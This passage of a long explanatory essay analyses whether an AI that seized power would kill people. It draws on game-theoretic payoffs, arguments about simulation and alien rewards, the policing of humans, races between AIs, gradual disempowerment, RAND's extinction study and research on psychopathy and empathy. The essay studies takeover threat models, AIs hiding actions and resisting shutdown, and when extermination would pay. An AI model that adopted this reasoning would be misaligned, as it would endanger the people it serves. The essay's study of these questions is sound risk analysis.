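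The two sides can't escape the conflict by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. A law against deleting AIs isn't reliable either. Suppose humans keep exploiting the AI but treat it better, which gives it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise get. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting (1,500 against 1,000), and the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no concession works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves the humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

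Trade increases the total value available to both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own projects. In the model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can then make another. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence from human conflicts. In Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, there is less violence between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

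The model makes trade look better than it should. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. Yet if each side values the next deal 0.1% less than the present one, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, so attacking yields more however long the trading could last. The model also ends the game after an attack, whereas a real AI that won could go on producing things by itself, so the value of keeping people depends on how much more it would produce with them than without them. Even when trade offers the most, a side that expects the other to attack still does best to attack.

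How well the proposal works depends on the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more. Now suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth of the resources. The AI could then expect 99.8% from fighting, so it would leave people at most 0.2% to avoid a war. By comparison, farming alone now takes up about a third of the world's land.

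Salib and Goldstein accept that their case fails for an AI that could easily overpower humanity and had nothing to gain from trade. They write that "We are dead either way", whether or not such an AI has rights. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, because even one that was better than people at every task might still want to hire them.

Whether an AI would keep people alive for their work depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of energy, it will not spend any on feeding workers who are less efficient than it is, and it has an incentive to take all the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of computer chips, it might give people food and medicine in exchange for maintaining its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. Salib and Goldstein add that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage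 by building fusion reactors. But an AI with plenty of energy and materials would build more chip factories, so a chip shortage seems temporary in an economy that doubles every year. The fusion reactors would also produce enough waste heat to make Earth uninhabitable.

Rights might also help an AI grow strong enough not to need them, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. Their proposal could make a takeover less likely while AIs are about as strong as people. It offers little protection from the AI in the byproduct argument, an indifferent superintelligence that has already taken over.

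### People as something to study

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI which wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of it. A planet with people on it is surely more interesting than a bare one, but the AI could also fill the space with new kinds of minds or with instruments for studying physics. For Musk's argument to hold, the AI would have to find people more interesting than anything else it could make from the same resources.

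An AI that didn't value knowledge for its own sake might still value information about people as a means to other goals. One of Soares's critics objected that his argument leaves out the value people might have for science. Humanity is the only known example of a species that evolved intelligence and built AI, and an AI that expected to meet others in space might want to understand how that happens. Destroying this evidence before learning how it could be useful would be careless. Sparing people might take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so the knowledge would not have to be worth much to justify keeping them alive.

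Curiosity gives an AI a reason to prevent the complete loss of humanity, but a poor reason to leave most people alive and free, because research rarely needs a whole population. Biologists can still study the extinct Xerces blue butterfly from museum specimens. An AI could keep detailed records, brain scans and a few thousand people, and learn most of what eight billion could teach it. It might also harm the people it kept, as scientists confine and often kill the mice they study.

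### Payment from beings elsewhere

The remaining selfish reason to spare people is that someone else might reward the AI for sparing them or punish it for killing them. This would apply even if people had nothing useful or interesting to offer. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano and others discussed several forms this might take.

In the simplest case, an AI that spread through space might meet alien civilisations, or AIs they had built, that cared about humans and would give it something in return for them. One commenter asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of alien, so some could care even if the average one doesn't. The AI might also worry that a stronger civilisation would treat it the way it had treated humans.

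Another possibility is that the AI is living in a simulation, a world that someone else is running on a computer. Christiano imagines a humanity that has kept control of its own AIs and uses some of its wealth to create simulated ones that wrongly believe they have taken over. Any that treat their humans kindly receive real resources. An AI that had just won could not be certain that it wasn't in such a test. If *p* is the chance that it is, *r* the reward and *c* the cost of sparing people, with *r* and *c* both measured as shares of what a real winner would own, then kindness pays when

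*p* × *r* > *c*

If keeping people alive used a billionth of the resources and might bring a reward worth a thousandth of them, a one-in-a-million chance of that reward would be enough to break even.

In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate might still cooperate if each can predict how the other reasons. An AI might help beings it will never meet because it expects that they, following the same reasoning, are helping it. A variant called evidential cooperation in large worlds is based on the idea that a big enough universe contains many agents who think alike. If the AI gives a little weight to what others value, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are giving a little weight to what it values. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care "a tiny, tiny bit" about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation.

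Soares has looked at evidential cooperation several times and says it has always seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him. He calls the whole family of arguments galaxy-brained and finds them relatively implausible, though he doesn't claim high confidence. He does think it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he objects that people don't have this in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't just leave them alone. Another commenter thought relying on helpful aliens amounted to giving up. That is a sensible objection to planning around such aliens, but it isn't evidence that they wouldn't pay.

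The simulation argument also requires the AI to believe that whoever might be testing it is more likely to reward mercy than something else. Other simulators could reward it for expanding quickly, or for serving some value that has nothing to do with humans, and the AI could not satisfy them all. Christiano can answer that any civilisation that builds AI has a stake in how AIs treat their makers, so mercy is more likely to be tested than most other things. Nobody has a good way to calculate these probabilities, yet Greenblatt's hopeful estimate of survival after a takeover depends heavily on rewards of this kind.

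Outsiders might also buy something that doesn't require keeping people alive. Soares's aliens buy stored brain states, which the AI could collect before everyone's body died and hand over millions of years later. To protect people living on Earth, the buyers would have to insist that those people be kept alive there, and the AI would have to expect them to check.

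## Killing people as rivals, and whether everyone could be killed

People with nothing to offer an AI could still be dangerous to it, and it would then gain by killing them even if it had no use for their land or energy. Christiano ranks pure indifference as a smaller danger than war between AIs, killing by weak AIs during a takeover, and preferences that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. In all these other cases, an AI could gain far more by killing people than the billionth of its resources at stake in the byproduct argument.

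### A second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. It could try to monitor everyone instead, but he writes that people would look for ways around the monitoring and that killing them would probably be easier.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, replied that policing people would take very few resources. An AI that had taken over could give every person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the person's home and power supply. Suppose each person had ten guards that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 terawatts, about one 50-trillionth of the Sun's output.

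One objection is that the guards would have to succeed every time. A participant in a related discussion imagined humanity surviving for 10³⁶ years, long enough for some genius to work out in their head how to build an AI and then find a computer the guards had missed. But the guards could improve over that time too, and an escaped AI would start with almost nothing against an opponent that controlled galaxies.

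The same participant made the better point that even a minor threat would give an indifferent AI reason to kill everyone if living with the threat were more trouble than the killing. Either option would take the AI very little effort, but a single massacre might well take less than guarding people forever. Shulman's reply therefore doesn't show that an indifferent AI would spare people, but it does show that a dominant AI with even slight concern for them could let them live with little sacrifice.

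### Why a weaker AI has more reason to kill

An AI's slight concern for people protects them much less if the AI could still lose. The invented numbers in this table illustrate how the amount of concern needed to protect people depends on the AI's lead, assuming the AI would lose everything if it lost power.

| The AI's lead | Chance of keeping power if people live | Chance if it kills them | Share of its resources that human survival must be worth to it |
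|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | 99.9999999% | 100% | A billionth |
| Clear | 99% | 99.9% | Almost a hundredth |
| Narrow | 60% | 70% | A tenth |

Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a very small motive to spare people might stop an AI from killing them through industrial expansion, but would probably not stop one that needed to kill in order to win. He adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that if many AIs went rogue, it would be more likely that at least one of them would benefit from mass death.

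A weak AI also has reasons for restraint. Greenblatt notes that it might want human allies for a while, and an AI without enough robots would need people to run its power stations. An AI may therefore be most dangerous when it no longer needs human workers but people can still threaten it. How long this period lasted would depend on how quickly the AI gained strength. Greenblatt, unlike Christiano, thinks industrial expansion is more likely to cause extinction than the takeover itself.

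### Why two sides that would prefer peace might fight

War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there is usually some division that each would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why people and AIs of roughly equal power might still fail to agree on one. He is one of the two writers who proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts.

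One reason is that they might disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of victory. Each then expects 56% of the total from fighting (0.7 × 0.8), and no division can give both sides 56%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AIs, because their abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war against them. People might also be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools.

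Another reason is that AIs are getting stronger. Suppose people would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and war would again destroy a fifth of everything. If they fight now, they can expect 48% of all resources for the next ten years, or 4.8 years' worth. If they make peace, the AI might offer them everything for the first year. But from the second year it could expect 72% from a war, so it would never settle for less, leaving people at most 28%. Over ten years, people would get about 3.5 years' worth. They therefore do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. The AI could solve the problem by promising to share more later, but nobody could make it keep that promise.

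A war might be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a border because each side expected the other to do the same. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave fewer obvious places to stop.

He restricts his analysis to AIs of about human-level power, since a vastly stronger one would not need to bargain. His solutions include capping increases in AI abilities, measuring those abilities better and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. All of these have to be in place before an AI gains a decisive lead.

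### A race between AIs

Even if people posed no threat to an AI, another AI might. Suppose two AIs start with equal amounts of industry and each doubles its industry every month. One stops expanding for a week to move people to safety, while the other continues. During that week the second AI's industry grows by about 17%, and the first AI's share of the total falls from 50% to about 46%. The first AI doesn't catch up afterwards, because both then grow at the same rate.

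The AI that paused has lost about 8% of what it would otherwise have had. That is 80 million times the one-billionth share that a lone AI might give up to keep people alive. The size of the loss depends on how fast industry grows.

| Time for industry to double | Share after a pause of one week | Share after a pause of one month |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| One month | 46% | 33% |
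| One week | 33% | 5% |

An AI willing to give up a thousandth of its resources for people would easily accept the delay needed to spare them if it had no rivals. In the monthly race, it would pause for only about two hours. If the AI with more industry could conquer the other, even a short pause might lead to the AI that paused losing everything. Christiano considers this kind of competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Moving a few days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it can greatly benefit one of them at the others' expense.

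Soares doesn't expect a long fight over resources, because he thinks a single AI could soon gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI could then pause without losing its lead.

Coordination would have a similar effect. If both AIs paused for the same week, each would keep its 50%, and together they would lose only the tiny amount that a lone AI would. An agreement to pause could work even if only one of them cared about people, since that AI could give the other a few resources in return for waiting. But each would need to know that the other had stopped.

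AIs might be better than people at making such agreements. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists three abilities that could change how powerful agents deal with one another: making credible commitments, modifying themselves or creating successors, and modelling other agents. Two AIs that could inspect each other's programs might be able to verify a promise that two governments would have to take on trust. They might also jointly build a successor to enforce the deal. But according to the agenda, failures to agree could become far more destructive as the parties grow more powerful.

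Better coordination among AIs wouldn't necessarily help people. Two indifferent AIs could agree to divide up the Earth instead of fighting each other, and several weak AIs could together defeat humans even if none of them could do so alone.

### Displacement without an attack

People could also lose power without any AI attacking them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AIs did all this work, businesses and governments would have much less reason to look after people.

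Nobody has to plan this, because a company that insists on human decisions loses to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which can often ignore their citizens.

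They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, or even get richer, but own a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence over its direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen to farmland. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, worth around $800. Covered with solar panels in average sunlight, the same hectare would produce about 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth around $90,000 at three cents each. Even if two thirds of that paid for the panels and their upkeep, the land would earn about forty times as much from electricity as from wheat. Farmers keep their land today partly because demand for electricity is limited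 and there is plenty of other land for panels. In a machine economy that always had a use for more power, farmers would have to charge about forty times as much for grain or sell their land.

High prices alone wouldn't cause extinction. People own nearly everything now, and if their investments grew along with the economy, they could pay more for food. Governments could also reserve farmland or give everyone an income. For everyone to die, people would also have to lose their property and government support, whether through debt, taxation, new laws or seizure. Whoever controlled the economy would then have to leave them no land, even in remote places. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible because human disempowerment would be global and permanent, and because people need substantial resources to flourish. But people need far fewer resources just to survive, so a few reserves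 of land could keep the species alive.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing decisions to AIs doesn't in itself disempower people permanently, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

The whole scenario may underestimate how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down, so society slides towards catastrophe in their account without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and reversals, perhaps well before the most powerful AIs exist, because people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

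This is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Strikes and protests would therefore work best early, while employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. Early resistance could stop people's gradual loss of power, but it could also start the kind of war that Goldstein describes.

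### Whether everyone could be killed

An AI with a reason to kill everyone might not be able to do it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

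The team examined three kinds of threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report's conclusions.

| Threat | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction |
| Pandemics | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, though it is unclear how AI would contribute |

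The difficulty in every case is killing the last survivors. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the full report warns that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker might combine several threats.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to have that as an objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to, but he says none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

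The study covered threats to a world in which people still run things and could notice and respond. It didn't cover an AI that had already taken over and expanded its industry several hundredfold, producing enough waste heat to make the planet uninhabitable. Its finding therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the byproduct argument, in which an AI kills everyone without meaning to. The study is more relevant to a weak AI fighting for control, which would find it very hard to kill everyone and might destroy its own electricity supply in the attempt.

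In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI would try to gain control first. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means, not only the three threats RAND chose, and take as long as it needed.

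The reply makes a convincing case that the AI could kill everyone, but it weakens the case that the AI would want to. If people had surrendered and posed no danger, the AI would have little reason to kill them as rivals. It might still need their land or dislike them, but whether humanity died out would then depend on the AI's other goals and on whether it cared about people even slightly.

Past disasters can't settle how resilient humanity is. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. An AI takeover is in the second group. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning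 over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so the agents' lack of these abilities is more reassuring than their behaviour.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die after a takeover. Levin, replying to his notes on the forum LessWrong, thinks a death toll near half is unlikely because people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, he argues, people would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also doubts that an AI that cared enough about people to take power without violence would then be willing to let billions die as a side effect.

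He also argues that defences tend to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it is defeated. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share of the passengers.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
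|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% die | 8% |
| Everyone dies, or a tiny number survive as if in a zoo | 29% |

These estimates cover all outcomes, including those in which no AI takes over. Levin calculates that if one does, the expected death toll is about 89% of humanity. This figure assumes that the AI fails to take over in nearly all the cases with few deaths. So he gives almost no weight to a takeover like the German conquest of the Netherlands, in which people give up after relatively few deaths. An AI that could take power through persuasion, threats or people's growing dependence on it might never face the desperate resistance he describes.

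His argument is stronger for an AI that starts expanding before its takeover is complete. People who learned that its factories would make their countries uninhabitable would try to destroy the factories. An AI that had wanted only their land would then have a reason to kill them as enemies.

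## What keeps humans from harming one another

Step 5 of the chain is the claim that nothing like a conscience would stop an AI from killing people when it could gain from their deaths. People who find this obvious usually assume that feelings hold humans back, so a machine without feelings would have no restraint. Psychologists can test whether feelings restrain humans, because some people lack part of the usual emotional response to others' suffering.

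### Knowing and caring

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A con artist needs cognitive empathy to see that a widow is lonely, but affective empathy would make it harder to defraud her. A superintelligence could have superb cognitive empathy and no affective empathy.

People with psychopathy come closest to this combination. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed that most humans have a "violence inhibition mechanism", which psychopathic people may lack. Dogs usually stop attacking when a beaten opponent bares its throat, and Blair thought that a frightened face or a cry of pain has a similar effect on people. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*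 describes how a child might learn morality this way. The child hits someone and finds the victim's distress unpleasant, which works as a punishment. Eventually even the thought of hitting feels bad. A child who isn't bothered by the distress isn't punished in this way, and so doesn't learn to avoid hitting people.

Blair tested this in 1995 with a task that psychologists had designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair put similar questions to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic men in British secure hospitals. The psychopathic men failed to make the distinction and tended to call everything wrong, whatever the authorities allowed. This was unexpected, because someone who doesn't grasp why hitting is special should treat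 it like talking in class, as acceptable if the authorities allow it. Blair suspected that the men wanted to show how much they had reformed.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of wrongful acts and asked them to pick out the ones that were morally wrong regardless of any rule. They told the prisoners how many such acts there were, so a prisoner could not do well by calling every act morally wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough data to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

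Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) found similar results in the largest summary of such research, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, which combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants in total. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five others. The rest used questionnaires about the reasons behind moral choices.

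| Samples | Number | Correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Questionnaires about moral reasons | 11 | 0.10 |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If you picked two participants at random, the more psychopathic one would give the more atypical answers only about 54% of the time. Even this may overstate psychopathic people's deficit in moral understanding, because Marshall and colleagues followed the usual practice and counted a willingness to push the man as atypical. Someone who would kill one person to save five may understand morality well and be a utilitarian, a person who judges acts by their total effect on welfare.

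Marshall and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care enough to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found some support for this among 102 French students. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they said was acceptable.

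Later findings are less consistent. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), a study of 60 offenders, describes the link between psychopathy and utilitarian answers as small and inconsistent. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports a more robust link between psychopathy and weak sensitivity to moral norms. In one experiment it covers, some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic people differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. The gap in understanding may also be limited to certain kinds of acts. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others but barely affected their judgements about injuring them.

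The evidence shows that people can know most of what others know about right and wrong and be much less moved by it. An AI that gave excellent ethical advice might likewise be unmoved by its own advice. The evidence doesn't show, however, that feelings are irrelevant to moral knowledge.

### Recoiling from the act

An aversion to performing violent acts, as well as pity for the victim, may keep people from harming one another. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating murder*, asked volunteers to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The volunteers knew that nobody could get hurt. The researchers measured how much the volunteers' small blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed significantly more in people who performed the acts than in people who watched someone else perform them or who made similar nonviolent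 movements. People with stronger stress reactions were also less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

Concern for a victim can't easily explain this result, since there was no victim, and anyone worried about the experimenter should have disliked watching the act nearly as much as performing it. Miller and Cushman (2013) therefore distinguish an aversion to bad outcomes from an aversion to the act itself in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, and argue that aversion to the act also shapes what people condemn.

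People's aversion to harming others has limits. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, people acted out dilemmas in physical and virtual simulations, one of which used a device that felt like a human body. They were more likely to sacrifice one person to save several than people who only answered questions about the dilemmas. Seeing the victims they could save may have mattered more to them than the feel of the violence.

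An aversion to violent acts would also do little to prevent byproduct extinction. Builders who covered the Xerces blue butterfly's dunes with houses did nothing that felt like killing a butterfly. Similarly, an AI could starve billions of people by covering farmland with solar panels, and it might have no aversion to installing them even if it were averse to shooting someone.

### Damage to the emotional brain

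Brain injuries give more direct evidence that feeling causes restraint. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) describes six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The study compared them with healthy people and people with injuries elsewhere in the brain. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if a baby cries, and the only way to keep the baby quiet is to smother it. The six patients were more likely than the others to approve of such acts, but they answered other kinds of moral question normally.

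A 2018 review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports the same pattern in several later groups of patients, who also decide faster. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study that measured sweating, a common sign of emotion. Healthy people who sweated more were less likely to endorse killing for the greater good, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage did not show this response before endorsing it. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more emotionally aroused than healthy people and more often refused to harm even one person.

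Most of these studies involve only a handful of people, because the injuries are rare. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) instead examined patients with dementia. Those who were less averse to harming others tended to have less empathic concern and to behave more antisocially. Their aversion was unrelated to executive functioning, which includes skills such as planning and self-control. Some of the analyses had only about 30 people, but the results fit the view that people can become less averse to harming others while their other abilities stay intact.

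The six patients in the Koenigs study are nonetheless poor models of an indifferent AI. They approved of smothering the baby to save more lives, so they still cared how many people died. Damage to this region also leaves some patients more irritable, so it doesn't produce a person without emotions. The damage seems to remove one barrier to killing but leave much of the rest of morality in place.

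### Morality without typical empathy

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, uses the example of autistic people to argue that feeling for others is not the only source of moral restraint. Psychologists have often described autism as involving a lack of empathy, yet many autistic people are conscientious, sometimes more so than those around them. Kennett attributes this to a concern for reasons. People who find others' feelings hard to read can still work out that a rule that applies to others must also apply to themselves, and can care a great deal about being consistent. She thinks this supports Immanuel Kant, who based morality on reason, over David Hume, who based it on feeling.

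Her comparison of autism with psychopathy has some experimental support. In a study that Blair published a year after his study of psychopathic men, autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones, although they had trouble working out what other people believed.

However, the difficulties that psychologists report in autism lie mostly in cognitive empathy. An autistic man may not notice that a remark has upset his friend, then feel terrible when he finds out. If so, he behaves well partly because others' distress moves him, as Hume would expect. The claim of a deficit is also disputed. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) objects to philosophers who have argued from it that autistic people are less than full moral agents, or even outside the moral community. If autistic people don't really lack empathy, they can't serve as examples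 of morality without it.

Kennett's case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that morality doesn't require feeling. It better supports the claim that a concern for rules and consistency can partly replace the quick emotional insight other people rely on. But someone who is concerned with consistency already cares about something, which may not be true of an AI.

### Feelings that cause harm

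Feelings can also make people treat others worse. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), argues that sharing other people's pain is a bad guide to helping them, because we most readily feel the pain of those who are close to us, attractive or similar to us. In one experiment he discusses, participants heard about a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for treatment of a fatal illness. Those told to imagine how she felt were more likely to move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more. In another, participants read about a student who was short of money and about to compete for a cash prize. When the student seemed distressed, some participants made her rival eat more hot sauce, though the rival had done nothing wrong.

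The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that empathy is a weak motive and that people can have moral values without it. But neither he nor Bloom recommends a mind without emotions. Bloom favours compassion, which is warm concern for others without sharing their pain. Prinz thinks that anger at injustice and guilt about one's own conduct do more for morality than empathy does, and that moral judgements are themselves emotional.

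Anger at injustice also causes a great deal of killing. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated. People who carry out honour killings, feuds, lynchings or brutal punishments usually believe that the victim deserves it, or that a loyal relative or citizen has a duty to act. Whether this is true of most violence depends on how broadly one defines a moral motive, and the claim fits robbery badly. Still, the many examples suggest that conscience can cause harm as well as prevent it.

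An AI without emotions would be less likely to kill as an end in itself, because it would have no wish for revenge, no pride to defend and no contempt for the weak. But the argument that it would kill people as a byproduct of competing for resources doesn't depend on hatred. Rai and two colleagues reported in 2017 that when people saw victims as less than human, they became more willing to harm them for gain but no more willing to harm them on moral grounds. People who punish seem to need a victim who can understand and suffer, whereas people who kill for money find it easier if the victim hardly matters to them. An indifferent AI would be an extreme case of killing for gain, since its victims wouldn't matter to it at all.

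Humans have also killed without needing to hate their victims. In 1781 the crew of the British slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 enslaved Africans into the sea, and the ship's owners then filed an insurance claim for them as lost cargo.

### Law, reputation and equal power

People behave well partly because they expect trouble if they don't. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's police. Robberies in Copenhagen then rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred, according to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes. Fraud and embezzlement, in which the victim can usually identify the culprit, hardly increased. The war may explain some of the rise in robberies. Even then, the great majority of Danes robbed nobody, evidently because conscience, habit and the opinion of neighbours were enough to restrain them.

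Incentives can restrain even people with little conscience. According to *The Psychopath*, a Metapsychology review of a book Blair co-wrote, psychopathic people will use violence to get what they want if they have no more acceptable means, so their intelligence and social position affect how violent they are. A charming, well-educated person with no pity can often get money and status more safely through a career than through robbery.

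The same could be true of an AI that still depended on people, whether or not it had any feelings. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom as writing that an artificial mind need not care about things such as its reputation for their own sake. It could still protect its reputation, as a company does, for as long as it needed customers, contracts and electricity from people. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider such self-interested reasons along with two other routes from intelligence to good behaviour: lasting benevolent dispositions and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They argue that it is unsafe to count on any of the three unless developers deliberately design for it.

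Self-interest keeps people from harming one another because no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. He argued that this vulnerability gives everyone a reason to accept common rules. Some humans have had far more power than others, but even a dictator is vulnerable while asleep and depends on guards.

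In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a case without this rough equality, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us regret hurting them. He thought that compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice and they could own no property against our will. People would be in the same position after an AI takeover. Law and self-interest would no longer protect them, and an indifferent AI would lack the compassion that Hume relied on instead.

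### Whether reasoning alone could make a mind moral

Someone might reply that a superintelligence wouldn't need compassion, because it could work out that killing people is wrong. Philosophers have long debated whether knowing that an act is wrong changes how one behaves.

Hume argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. You can work out that a mushroom is poisonous, but this stops you from eating it only because you want to live. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, a mind that wanted only paperclips could learn every fact about human suffering without acquiring a reason to prevent it. Sentimentalists, like Hume, trace morality to feelings, while rationalists trace it to reason.

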